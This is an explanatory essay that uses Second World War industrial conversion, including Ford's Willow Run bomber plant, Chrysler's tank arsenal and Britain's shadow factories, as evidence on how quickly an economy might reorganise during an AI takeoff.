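# Industrial conversion in the Second World War as evidence on how fast an economy could reorganise around AI

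## The argument from wartime conversion and the facts it rests on

During the Second World War the United States and Britain switched much of their civilian industry to making weapons. Car firms built aircraft engines and tanks, a Chicago jukebox maker produced carbines, and builders put up aircraft plants and shipyards faster than anyone had in peacetime. The American aircraft industry made about 3,100 planes in 1937, most of them small private ones, and more than 96,000 in 1944. Conversion means turning an existing firm, workforce or plant from civilian products to war products. It is distinct from building new plants, though both happened at the same time and the same firms often did both.

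Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the war years as evidence about how long an AI takeoff would take. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming research and the economy. Its length would depend only partly on the AI systems, because people have to build the robot factories and data centres, and firms have to rearrange their work before a more capable program changes what they produce. Such changes have usually been slow, but some of them happened quickly during the war.

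### The argument in steps

An adjustment lag is the time between when a reason to change production arises and when the new production reaches its planned rate. For a bomber plant, it runs from when more bombers are needed to the first month in which the plant delivers the scheduled number. Compression means shortening the lag in calendar time, regardless of how much money or efficiency is lost. A builder who finishes a factory in half the usual time by hiring three crews has compressed the lag, even though the crews get in each other's way and waste a lot of money.

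The argument then goes like this:

1. In peacetime, firms take years to build plants, train workers and rearrange production around something new.
2. In the war, British and American industry did comparable things much faster, so physical necessity cannot explain most of the peacetime delay.
3. An AI takeoff could put firms and governments under similar pressure, from competitors in the market or from rival states.
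4. Forecasts of an AI takeoff should therefore not assume peacetime adjustment lags.

The conclusion is a reason not to copy peacetime lags into a forecasting model, but it doesn't provide figures to replace them. Estimating those figures requires knowing which delays shrank, by how much, and why. The third step is also weaker than it looks, because the pressure in 1942 came from a government that could order carmakers to stop making cars, while a company that fears a competitor can't give its suppliers such orders.

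The second step, the historical one, can mean that the output of particular goods can grow fast, that organisations can change fast, or that both can happen without great loss. Production counts are good evidence about output but poor evidence about organisations, because a government can multiply its aircraft by paying for new plants beside the old ones while most other firms carry on much as before. To learn how fast organisations change, one has to follow single firms and time how long each took to make an unfamiliar product at the planned rate. Even a firm that changed quickly and raised its output fast can have wasted enough labour and materials to bankrupt it in peacetime.

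Which claim matters depends on the forecast. Estimating how soon industry could produce a million robots a year mainly requires the claim about output. Estimating how soon banks and hospitals will reorganise around AI requires the claim about organisations, and must also account for the productivity J-curve, a dip in measured productivity that can come before the gains. The claim about loss matters wherever private owners pay for the change, because shareholders will not accept some costs that a state fighting for survival would.

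Economists usually measure that kind of loss with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. The economist Alexander Field, in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), gives capital a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth + 0.7 × labour growth)

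Suppose a plant raises its output by 12% in a year, using 10% more hours of work and 20% more machinery and floor space. Its combined input has grown by 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%, so TFP has fallen by about 1%, even though output per hour has risen by nearly 2%. Counting only aircraft, or even aircraft per worker, would miss this fall. Field can therefore argue that American manufacturing became less productive during the war even though its arms output rose sharply.

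### How large the American programme was

On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for money to rearm. In his *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, he said he wanted the country to be able to build at least 50,000 planes a year. He also asked for a programme that would supply the Army and Navy with 50,000 planes. Later accounts often confuse this total with the annual rate. The annual rate was the more startling figure because, by Roosevelt's own figures, American capacity for warplanes had only just risen from about 6,000 a year to more than twice that.

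The United States produced 96,359 planes in 1944, including 16,048 heavy bombers, according to *War Production in 1944* (1945), the official report of the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war industry. That output far exceeded the goal, which critics had called a wild fantasy, as Correll recounts in *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013).

Counting planes understates the growth, because a four-engined bomber takes far more metal and labour than a trainer. By weight, American aircraft output in 1944 was about 64 times that of 1939. Most of that growth came late. According to the War Production Board's figures, the industry built planes with a combined airframe weight of 95 million pounds in the eighteen months from July 1940 to December 1941. It built ten times as much in the twelve months of 1944, a monthly rate fifteen times higher.

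Other munitions followed a similar path. At constant prices, total munitions output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, reports that government consumption and investment rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945. Federal outlays rose similarly, from 9.8% of GDP in fiscal year 1940 to 43.6% in 1944, and defence outlays alone rose from 1.7% to 37.8%, according to the table *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt* in the Economic Report of the President (2011). *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2013), which uses revised GDP figures, puts the 1944 share of total outlays a little lower, at 40.7%.

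The 64-fold increase, though a striking precedent for anyone who expects robot production to explode, occurred in one industry that started out tiny. The economy as a whole grew far less. The War Production Board estimated total American output, in 1939 dollars, at $111 billion in 1941 and $135 billion in 1944, a rise of 22%. War output rose by $44 billion over the same period while all other output fell by $20 billion, so nearly half of the increase in war production came out of other uses. Hiring the unemployed also helped. The Board counted five million unemployed in 1941 and fewer than one million in 1944, although Ilzetzki judges that the economy was already close to full employment when the country entered the war. The wartime record is thus much stronger evidence that a rich economy can concentrate its resources on a few products than that it can grow several times over in a few years.

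### What Nathan and Kuznets doubted

In 1942 the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets doubted whether the American economy could carry out the whole military programme for 1942 and 1943. Nathan chaired the War Production Board's Planning Committee, and Kuznets worked for him. Accounts of the 50,000 planes often say instead that the two declared that goal out of reach and then watched industry pass it. Ilzetzki tells roughly this version, though his footnote places their doubts in the "feasibility dispute" of 1942.

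Kuznets assessed the programme by national income, raw materials, machine tools and labour, according to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a history of the dispute. He found that the munitions planned for 1943 would need more copper, zinc, nickel and rubber than the country could get, and that some kinds of machine tool needed for 1942 would take more than two years to supply. Nathan recommended stretching the 1942 goals through 1943, which meant putting off the invasion of Europe until 1944. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, wanted the findings suppressed, but the government accepted them.

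The economists' estimates were fairly accurate. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that on 20 February 1942 Nathan presented an analysis estimating that the country could produce $40 billion worth of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. The War Production Board later reported output of $44.3 billion and $64.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the Board valued everything at August 1943 unit costs, but the estimates were only about a tenth too low. The official schedule for 1942, at $47 billion, was too high by a somewhat smaller margin. Some of Roosevelt's targets were further off. After Pearl Harbor he called for 125,000 aircraft in 1943, a number the industry did not reach even in 1944.

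So wartime production is evidence against dismissing a large number just because it is large, but not against adding up the copper, machine tools and workers. A forecaster who says that a robot build-out will run into a shortage of a particular input is reasoning as Kuznets did, and citing 1944 does not rebut that argument.

### When it started and how long it took

The United States began mobilising its industry before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the huge rise in production took longer than is commonly thought.

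The build-up began with foreign orders. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed, a contract worth several times the firm's annual revenue, and France paid for large numbers of engines and some of the factory space to make them. Roosevelt told Congress in May 1940 that foreign orders accounted for most of the recent doubling in capacity. Correll notes that by the time of Pearl Harbor, factories had begun producing most of the aircraft types that the Army's air arm fought the war with.

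Yet factories had produced very little military equipment. Field calculates that by December 1941 the United States had done barely 5% of its real defence spending for the period from 1940 to the end of the war, and that industry had finished only 1 in 12 of the aircraft it would build in those years. Almost nothing was rationed except machine tools. The attack on Pearl Harbor did speed up production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, tested monthly munitions output for breaks in trend and found that growth rose sharply in January 1942 for most kinds of weapon.

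| Date | Months from Roosevelt's goal | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1938–39 | before | Britain and France place large orders with American aircraft firms |
| August 1939 | −9 | Roosevelt creates the War Resources Board, the first mobilisation agency |
| May 1940 | 0 | Roosevelt asks for capacity to build 50,000 planes a year |
| March 1941 | 10 | Congress passes Lend-Lease, which supplies the Allies without immediate payment |
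| December 1941 | 19 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; about 5% of real defence spending and 1 in 12 aircraft already lie in the past |
| January 1942 | 20 | Roosevelt creates the War Production Board; the government orders an end to passenger-car production |
| May 1943 | 36 | Roosevelt creates the Office of War Mobilization, the last of the main co-ordinating agencies |
| November 1943 | 42 | Economic mobilisation peaks |
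| March 1944 | 46 | Aircraft output peaks |

Production peaked in November 1943, but total output was higher in 1944 than in 1943 because production started 1943 at a much lower level and declined only slowly during 1944.

The length of the adjustment lag depends on the starting date. The peak came three and a half years after Roosevelt's speech and 23 months after Pearl Harbor. The War Production Board admitted that for the first 20 months of American participation, more items missed their schedules than met them. Counting from Pearl Harbor makes the conversion look faster than it was, because it leaves out the preparation. The country spent much of 1941 building the plants that made the weapons of 1943. Construction made up 37% of the combined value of munitions and war construction in 1941, but under 5% in 1944.

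Accounts differ on how much of this delay was avoidable. *Industrial Mobilization*, a chapter of military history, blames inefficient organisation, noting that Washington took from August 1939 to May 1943 to settle on its agencies, and holds that output "could have been even higher". If so, better management could have shortened the delay, which helps the argument about AI. Landon-Lane and Rockoff instead suspect that munitions arrived late because plants and tools take time to build. Field similarly finds it hard to see how mobilisation in 1942 and 1943 could have been any more immediate. The construction figures fit this explanation well, since construction peaked in 1942 and munitions output followed a year or more later. But these figures are little help in judging the nineteen months before Pearl Harbor, when much of the country still opposed entering the war and carmakers went on selling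 cars. The United States could have used some of that time better had it wanted to.

It is also hard to infer compression from these dates, because compression is the difference between the wartime lag and the lag that peacetime would have brought. Nobody in peacetime had tried to build 96,000 military aircraft in a year, so for the programme as a whole the peacetime lag is a guess. Estimates are more reliable for smaller tasks, above all the retooling of a car plant, which Detroit carmakers had done many times before the war and knew how to schedule.

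## How American car firms turned to aircraft, engines and tanks

For some war products, conversion mostly required the retooling that carmakers already did for each year's new models. Army trucks and jeeps are similar to cars, and *Arsenal in Transition*, a history of the industry's war work, describes many plants building them on the same floors where they had built cars (Wanek, 2026). But the yearly model change is a poor guide to harder conversions, such as from cars to bombers or aircraft engines, because unlike those conversions it leaves most of the machines and nearly all of the workers' skills in place.

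### Stopping, clearing and retooling

The firms stopped making cars fairly quickly once the government insisted. A compulsory cut of 43% took effect in August 1941, and the last passenger cars were built soon after the order of January 1942. By that July, Wanek reports, about 95% of the industry was working on defence. But once a firm stopped making cars, almost everything it still made was for the war, however little that was. The percentage would therefore have jumped even if war output had not grown, so it doesn't show that the firms had finished converting within six months. Defence work did grow, by 46% in the first two months after the stop.

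Clearing a production line took labour and somewhere to put the old machines, but refilling it was harder. A carmaker first had to sort its machine tools (the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal to shape) into those that could do the new work and those that couldn't. When Ford prepared to build aircraft engines designed by Pratt & Whitney, its existing tools covered about a tenth of what it needed, and it had to design 8,128 new ones. A car engine of the 1930s weighed about seven pounds per horsepower and rarely ran above a quarter of its full power, whereas an aircraft engine weighed one or two pounds per horsepower and regularly ran at full power. Aircraft engine makers therefore had to cut away far more metal and work to much finer tolerances, which is why Ford needed so many new tools.

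New machine tools took six to twelve months to arrive, which could delay a carmaker's conversion however quickly it cleared its factory floor. About 200 small firms made most of the country's machine tools, and many feared bankruptcy if they expanded and orders then stopped. Customers lengthened the wait by ordering tools only after settling the main contract, and some hoarded tools that other plants needed.

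The drawings were a problem too. Aircraft firms had built in small batches, with skilled mechanics who filled in missing details from experience and foremen who knew much of the plan from memory. When Ford took on the B-24, a four-engined bomber, it found drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and some contradicted others. Its engineers redrew the whole aircraft so that a newcomer could follow the plans. This increased the number of drawings from about 7,500 to more than 20,000, compared with about 2,000 for a light tank of the period.

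Toolmakers used the drawings to make jigs, which hold parts in position while workers join them, and dies, which press sheet metal into shape. The jigs were large and elaborate because an aircraft's thin, curved aluminium skin won't keep its shape during assembly. Ford used hard steel dies instead of the soft metal ones that aircraft makers favoured. The steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, The Henry Ford museum's commentary on photographs of Ford's bomber factory. They made sense for thousands of identical parts, but much less sense for a part that the Army was about to redesign.

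All this drawing and toolmaking shortened training. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, judges that firms could probably never have taught enough people the varied skills of a 1939 aircraft worker. Instead, firms split the work into jobs a beginner could do and relied on the tooling for accuracy. They also employed many inspectors. At Ford's aircraft-engine plant, inspectors made up about 3,000 of some 15,500 employees.

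### How much of it was conversion

Carmakers and officials disagreed about how much of the industry's plant could do war work. Early estimates ran from 15% to 50%, with the carmakers' near the bottom. The carmakers had a motive to estimate low, since they were selling a lot of cars and plant judged unfit for war work could go on making them. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later told senators that the industry had supplied inaccurate figures. The senators observed that carmakers changed their minds only after the government had made car production impossible. Wanek, however, finds no direct evidence of deliberate deception.

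The low estimate is believable for aircraft engines, because few of Ford's tools could be used to make them. It is also believable for final assembly of tanks and bombers, which needed enormous reinforced buildings that few carmakers had. It is hard to believe for trucks. A single percentage for the whole industry means little, because the figure depended on what the government wanted a plant to make.

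Under the resulting plans, as of October 1941, car firms expected to do 62% of their defence work in new plants, which the government paid for, and 38% in converted ones. So most of what people call the conversion of Detroit was, at that point, car firms managing new plants. The converted share probably rose after January 1942, once the old plants had nothing else to make, but some of the largest projects were still new ones. Chrysler's Dodge division built an engine plant in Chicago with as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had occupied at the start of 1941, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In late 1943, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor, the plant still had only about three-quarters of the roughly 7,000 tools it needed.

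### Willow Run

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, is the most famous case of a carmaker turning to aircraft, and also one of the slowest. In December 1940 the Army's air arm turned its attention to the B-24 bomber. It wanted far more of them than their designer, Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego, could build. Consolidated had completed seven by then, according to Quigley's account for the Warfare History Network. The Army formed a pool of firms in which Ford would make 100 sets of parts a month in a new plant, and Consolidated and Douglas would assemble them at Fort Worth and Tulsa.

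Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited San Diego, thought that Consolidated built bombers the way a tailor makes a suit, and spent a night working out how to finish a bomber every hour. In his account, which the consultancy Strategos reprints, he sketched on hotel notepaper a building a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. His team divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, and established aircraft makers considered the hourly rate preposterous, according to the museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In 1941, when Roosevelt approved a much larger bomber programme, planners raised the factory's monthly target to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete aircraft.

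Builders broke ground on the plant in the spring of 1941. Ford completed its first B-24 part two days after Pearl Harbor and flew its first bomber on 15 May 1942, Business Insider reports. The project had gone well up to then. In the seventeen months since the decision, Ford had redrawn the plans for the aircraft, made much of the tooling and put up the building. The three jobs overlapped.

Willow Run then produced very little for a long time. In February 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war contracts, announced an inquiry because there was "virtually no production" at the plant, according to the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943). That September, union leaders representing 35,000 workers there called it "one of the outstanding failures of this war". In a letter, which the press report *Running Of Ford Bomber Plant* summarises, they complained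 that Ford kept sending aircraft elsewhere for final assembly and was putting up another large building without the workers to fill it.

The senators who visited in February blamed a shortage of workers and changes in the design. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports that Edsel Ford, the company's president, told them more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, 5,000 of them for the armed forces. The plant then employed 30,000. Ilzetzki cites a history of the war economy that puts quits at Willow Run as high as 50% a month, against an average of about 4% in aircraft plants. The 50% figure can only describe a brief episode or one part of the workforce, because Edsel Ford's numbers imply losses of about 5% a month, and he had good reason to stress the problem.

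A housing shortage made it harder to keep workers. Willow Run stood on farmland about 30 miles from Detroit, with far too few houses nearby, so many workers commuted a long way or lived in makeshift quarters. When Bell Aircraft built a bomber plant at Marietta, Georgia, it put up hundreds of houses next door and ran buses from as far as 60 miles away. Planners could choose where to put a plant, and those at Willow Run chose the site before working out where 30,000 people would live.

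Design changes were the other official explanation. Ford's method depended on a fixed design, but the Army kept altering the bomber. Wanek reports that 372 changes to the initial design took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling, and that further changes to the nose turret in 1943 required about 262,000 more hours. In January 1943 Consolidated was using 24,800 hours of labour to build each B-24 at San Diego, so the total of about 600,000 hours would have built only about 24 bombers. Most of the damage must have come from workers waiting for parts while toolmakers rebuilt the dies and jigs that made them, because Ford's closely timed line had little slack.

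Changing designs and restless workers do not fully excuse Ford, because other airframe makers had them too. *The Production Record* finds that Ford got into production later than most of these firms, had trouble adapting car methods to airframes and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought.

Willow Run finally worked in 1944. In April its employees built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, on two nine-hour shifts, six days a week. That was about one an hour, as Sorensen had promised, but still short of the 20 a day that Edsel Ford had told the senators to expect by the end of 1943. That year the plant built 92 million pounds of airframe in total, more than half as much as all of Germany.

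The adjustment lag depends slightly on which of Ford's targets is used. The plant was making nearly one bomber an hour by March 1944, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. At 18 hours a day, that is well over the 350 bombers and sets of parts a month planned in 1941. Ford therefore took at most 39 months from the decision to reach its official planned output, and 40 months to reach its April peak. In the spring of 1943, two years after the groundbreaking, Truman was investigating why the factory made so little, although Sorensen later wrote that it took two years to build and came through on schedule.

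Of the 40 months Willow Run took to reach its full rate, 17 came before the first bomber flew and 23 came after. Treating the first finished product as the end of the conversion would therefore miss more than half of it. The plant reached its full rate just as American aircraft output peaked in March 1944, and the Army cut its aircraft programmes later that year. Ford had built 8,685 B-24s by the time production ended in 1945, about 6,800 complete and the rest as sets of parts, but Willow Run contributed few bombers for most of the time the country desperately needed them.

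### Why tanks and engines went faster

Chrysler did much better with tanks. The Army had built 35 of them between 1920 and 1935, with hand tools and to different designs, so the firm had no American mass-production methods to copy. William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who led the early production drive, asked Chrysler for a new factory, which became the Detroit Tank Arsenal. He was still reluctant to cut car production, and doubted that a car plant could accommodate the layout that tanks required.

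| | Willow Run | Detroit Tank Arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | December 1940: the Army turns to the B-24 | September 1940: construction begins |
| Plant | First part made in December 1941 | Complete in April 1941 |
| Full operation | March–April 1944 | Early 1942 |
| Approximate lag | 39–40 months | 16–18 months |

The two lags aren't perfectly comparable. Chrysler's is counted from the start of construction, so it leaves out a little planning. It also relies on Wanek's description of the arsenal as "fully operational", which is a looser test than a monthly total. These differences are too small to explain a gap of nearly two years.

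Chrysler did not have a stable design either. The Army scrapped the first tank before Chrysler could begin, and declared the second, the M3, obsolete when the firm had barely started making it. Chrysler was also short of machine tools, partly because the Army's tank builders ranked below the Navy and the air arm in the queue for them. K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, recalled that "we never once had all of the machine tools" the schedules called for. Changing designs and missing tools are therefore not enough to explain Willow Run's troubles, since they did not wreck the tank programme.

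The type of product mattered more, because tanks were simpler to build than bombers. An early light tank had about 14,000 parts, while a B-25, which is smaller than a B-24, had around 165,000, not counting its engines, instruments and 150,000 rivets. To start making the M3 tank, Chrysler needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures, which a company of its size could manage. Tank parts are also mostly thick, rigid metal, which car workers knew how to cast, cut and bolt together. Those workers already lived in Detroit, and Chrysler's tank arsenal was on the edge of the city. During the war, the arsenal and a second new plant, run by the Fisher Body division of General Motors, produced more than 40% of all American tanks.

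Aircraft engines were harder for the car firms to make than tanks but easier than bombers. They demanded more precision than anything in a car, but they were still machined metal, and the firms could borrow finished designs and people who knew how to make them. In June 1940 the British offered their Rolls-Royce Merlin for production in the United States. Knudsen pressed Ford to take it, but Henry Ford refused to build engines partly for Britain, and the Packard Motor Car Company accepted instead. That September Ford agreed to make Pratt & Whitney engines at a new plant in Dearborn. Time reported during the plant's construction that Ford had largely adopted Pratt & Whitney's production methods, and that experienced men from the firm had come to Detroit to teach and to learn. Even so, the magazine expected no production before the following August, eleven months after the agreement.

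Engine plants were also delayed by a lack of machine tools, which put Ford behind on deliveries in the spring of 1941 and Packard at other times. In 1944 the Army was still paying for an extra Packard plant to relieve a shortage of Merlin engines. Yet the car industry made about 56% of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines built in the United States during the war. Carmakers did not build a comparable share of finished aircraft, and Ford was the only firm from outside the aircraft industry to deliver complete aircraft in any quantity.

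### Modification centres

Carmakers could freeze a model for at least a year and arrange a whole factory around it. Aircraft firms asked the government to let them do the same, and the Army seriously considered it. The idea didn't work. Freezing a design would have given the air force more aircraft but worse ones, because the same bomber had to fly over deserts and the Arctic, hunt submarines and photograph enemy territory, and crews in combat kept asking for more guns, armour and range.

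Ford partly solved the problem by making design changes in blocks. It built a set number of bombers to the old design while its engineers prepared the tooling for the next version, then switched over all at once. This kept the line moving, but it meant building aircraft that everyone knew were out of date.

The Army bought standardised aircraft and altered them after they left the factory. General George Brett had found on a visit to Britain in 1941 that the British were reworking many of the American aircraft they received, which put great strain on their depots. He urged that American firms make as many of these changes as possible before shipment. The first American modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942. The aircraft makers were too busy to run the centres, so the Army turned to commercial airlines, which had maintenance shops and mechanics. One of them,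 Mid-Continent, prepared the B-25s that bombed Tokyo in April 1942. Twelve centres were working by that July, and 28 operated at one time or another.

At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, or about one for every thirty at the main airframe, engine and propeller firms in December 1943. The Army's own repair shops were still doing 40 to 50% of modifications at the end of 1943, and two large depots in Europe employed some 28,000 men, mostly on modification. Modifying finished aircraft was inefficient because mechanics had to open them up to reach places that had been easy to reach on the line. In one case they spent 8,000 hours altering an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

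Factories that became more productive don't seem to have done so by passing flawed or unfinished work to the centres, which also repaired production flaws. Ilzetzki tested this with the few centres that served a single factory. Employment at these centres rose and fell with hours worked at the factory, but had almost no relation to growth in the factory's output per hour.

The centres affect what a production figure means, because a bomber counted as output when it left the factory, though it might still need hundreds of hours of work before it was fit for combat. Monthly counts therefore make the lag look shorter than it was for the air crews. The Army did not risk slowing the lines by moving more of the changes back into the factories until the summer of 1944, when it was confident of getting enough aircraft.

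### Whose methods did the work

Many people at the time gave the car industry much of the credit for wartime aircraft production. The Aerospace Industries Association, the aircraft makers' own trade body, thought a substantial share belonged to firms with little or no experience of aviation, and singled out Willow Run for building more airframe weight in a year than any other plant had. The basic ideas for mass production did come from Detroit. Before the war, aviation managers had insisted that nobody could mass-produce something as complicated as an aircraft, but several of their firms later hired managers from the car industry to help them do it.

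But the timing suggests that this knowledge was not decisive. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft by the day of Pearl Harbor, and that none reached full production before 1943. In the first year of the war, aircraft came mainly from expanded plants that the aircraft firms already ran. Even in 1944, its best year, Willow Run supplied less than a tenth of American airframe production by weight.

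The aircraft firms also developed their own methods. Boeing's Seattle plant divided the aircraft among ever more small work areas instead of using a single long assembly line. It also abolished the central store for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in bins near the workers. Douglas invented a cutaway, three-dimensional style of drawing that people without training could read, and the rest of the industry copied it. Consolidated's San Diego plant, which Sorensen had compared to a tailor's shop, cut the labour in a B-24 from 24,800 hours to 14,500 during 1943, while Ford spent most of that year trying to get its factory to work.

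Established aircraft firms also struggled in new plants, so it would be unfair to blame Ford's lateness on its being a carmaker. Curtiss-Wright was due to start making dive-bombers at Columbus, Ohio, in December 1941 but started in September 1942. By mid-1943 it had not delivered one that the Navy considered fit for combat, as Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported. At Wright's new engine plant near Cincinnati, inspectors found about 30% of spare parts outside the specified tolerances, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation*. In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa and Fort Worth were running at a fifth of capacity or less. Both relied on Ford for parts, but the plants at Kansas City and Omaha, which had other suppliers, were no further along.

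On balance, the car industry's knowledge mattered most in engines, where car firms did much of the manufacturing. In airframes it supplied principles that the aircraft makers adapted to their own product, generally faster than Ford learned to build aeroplanes. Both industries then ran short of people who could run a large plant. The five leading airframe firms averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. According to a study quoted in *The Production Record*, one of the main limits on how fast the industry could grow was the time these firms needed to find managers and turn them into teams that could work together.

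## Britain's shadow factories and the value of early preparation

Britain brought car firms into aircraft production in 1936, more than three years before it went to war. The state paid for and owned "shadow factories", which private firms, often carmakers, built and ran for a fee. The factories, which weren't secret, got their name because each grew up in the shadow of a firm's ordinary works and drew on its staff.

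The Air Ministry, which equipped the Royal Air Force (RAF), drew up plans for a shadow industry in 1927 (Forbes, 2014, *Democracy at a disadvantage?*). The state owned the factories because private firms feared being left with useless plant once rearmament ended and would not pay for it. Private firms ran them because a state-run arms industry would have needed powers to direct skilled workers and managers, which ministers did not want in peacetime. Nazi Germany faced the same reluctance among its firms and built much the same kind of factory.

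### Dividing an engine among carmakers

The Air Ministry turned to carmakers because of a budget deadline. Officials planning the RAF's expansion had meant to leave much of the spending until after March 1939. When they learned that everything had to be finished by then, they moved £12 million into the two previous years, "quite arbitrarily and without working out any of its implications", according to a source quoted in Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*. The new budget implied almost 4,000 aircraft in 1937 instead of about 3,000, more than the aircraft industry could make. The ministry's senior civil servant proposed getting the rest from car firms that defence planners had already set aside for war work.

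The largest job was to make 4,000 Mercury engines, designed by the Bristol Aeroplane Company, by April 1939. The ministry wanted each firm to make half of the engine, so that the car industry would learn to build whole engines. Bristol and the carmakers wanted each firm to make one group of parts, because duplicating the work would double the cost of jigs and gauges and require much more supervision from Bristol. The ministry gave way because time was so short. Austin made crankshafts and also assembled and tested engines, Standard made cylinders, Rover made pistons, connecting rods and valves, Daimler made crankcases, and Humber made the blower, which forces air into the engine. Each firm's share came to roughly 700 hours of work per engine.

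This arrangement saved tooling but meant that one late firm could hold up the rest. In February 1937 Humber had received 210 of the 3,000 drawings of jigs and tools it needed. It then had trouble making the blower, and by December its delays threatened the output of the whole group.

The ministry caused some of the delay itself. It had authorised only 2,000 engines, including spares, and at the start of 1938 its production director was quietly advising factory managers to slow to the pace of the slowest firm so that they would not run out of work. Germany's annexation of Austria that March prompted the ministry to order another 2,000 engines. The firms put on night shifts, and all of them reached the target rate in October 1938, about 31 months after Bristol had agreed to the outline of the plan. The group still missed its deadline. It had made 3,147 engines by June 1939, but a year later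 it was making 747 a month.

The carmakers also learned to make the engine for less than Bristol did. Their first 500 engines cost an average of £1,915 each and their next 500 an average of £1,306, compared with nearly £1,500 for Bristol's own.

### Castle Bromwich

In 1938 Lord Nuffield's organisation, which made Morris cars, agreed to run a factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, that could build 240 Spitfire fighters a month. Construction began that July, according to the local history *Castle Bromwich Aerodrome*. By May 1940 the factory had not completed any Spitfires. On 20 May Lord Beaverbrook, the new minister of aircraft production, told the armaments firm Vickers-Armstrong, which owned the Spitfire's designer, Supermarine, to take over the factory. It finished 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September, according to the Birmingham Civic Society's *Blue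 plaque Spitfire factory*.

Accounts of the failure differ. The Civic Society blames Nuffield's managers for trying to build Spitfires like cars. WIAS's *Wartime Shadow Factory System*, by a local industrial archaeology society, blames Supermarine's constant design changes and calls Nuffield's removal "perhaps slightly unfair". Leo McKinstry, in The Spectator, quotes a memoir that complains of stoppages over pay and suggests left-wing extremists organised some of them. The aircraft maker Sir Richard Fairey wrote a damning report at Beaverbrook's request. But McKinstry's book, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Fewer problems with UK aircraft production in the 1930s*, concedes that Fairey believed his own factory should have had the Spitfire work.

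The best-documented causes were failures of management. Ritchie reports that Vickers found incomplete tooling, too few wing jigs, and a machine shop whose system for moving work along had completely broken down. Vickers ordered 24 more wing jigs, lent experienced staff and called in the equipment maker Joseph Lucas to reorganise the machine shop. Design changes can't be the whole explanation, because Supermarine's own factories averaged 77 Spitfires a month that spring. The managers' background in cars can't be the whole explanation either, since the carmaker Rootes had been building Blenheim bombers in a shadow factory since 1938.

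Vickers probably gets too much credit for the recovery. An aircraft normally took about six months from raw material to delivery, so unless Vickers brought in parts from elsewhere, the factory must have done much of the work on the first Spitfires under Nuffield. Ritchie concedes that the factory may already have overcome many of its early problems. Even under Vickers, in the last quarter of 1940, 29 months after construction began, it averaged only 76 Spitfires a month, less than a third of the planned rate. By 1944 it needed only half as much labour per Spitfire as Supermarine did. Heavy tooling for a single version of the aircraft eventually made production more efficient, but not in time for the Battle of Britain.

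### Ford's Merlin plant and a faster start at Chester

In 1939, Ford's British company began work on a shadow factory in Manchester to make the Rolls-Royce Merlin engine, which Packard later built in the United States. Engineers had to redraw the entire engine before Ford could mass-produce it, and they did this during 1940.

As with the B-24 in America, the original drawings probably left too much to skilled workers. In 1936 Rolls-Royce employed almost one handworker for every machine operator, while a modern factory had one for every six to eight operators. Ford divided the work into simple, repetitive tasks and moved it through a series of bays, each used for one process.

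Ford's Manchester plant produced its first engines in 1941. That was not obviously faster than Castle Bromwich, which finished its first Spitfire 23 months after construction began. Ford's success came later, in output and cost. Over five years it built only 2,000 fewer engines than Rolls-Royce's main factory at Derby built in seven, at 30% below the average cost of all the other makers. Ford made only five very similar versions of the Merlin, while Derby made more than 40. Ford also had more time, because the RAF was not counting on its engines in the summer of 1940 as it was on Castle Bromwich's Spitfires.

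A new plant could start much faster if an existing one supplied it. In September 1938 the Air Ministry asked Vickers to organise a large expansion of Wellington bomber production, including a state-funded assembly plant at Chester. Vickers' main factory at Weybridge and its subcontractors sent parts, and Chester assembled its first bombers in the last months of 1939. Chester completed 489 in its first year of production, compared with 203 in the first year at Weybridge, which had to start the Wellington from nothing.

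| | Starting point | First output | Rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury engine group | March 1936: Bristol agrees to the outline plan | By June 1938 | Target rate in October 1938 |
| Chester | September 1938: the ministry approaches Vickers | Late 1939 | About 62 bombers a month by the end of its first year, against 100 first planned for Chester and a sister plant together |
| Castle Bromwich | July 1938: construction begins | June 1940 | 76 Spitfires a month in late 1940, against 240 planned |

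### What Britain produced, and when it built the capacity

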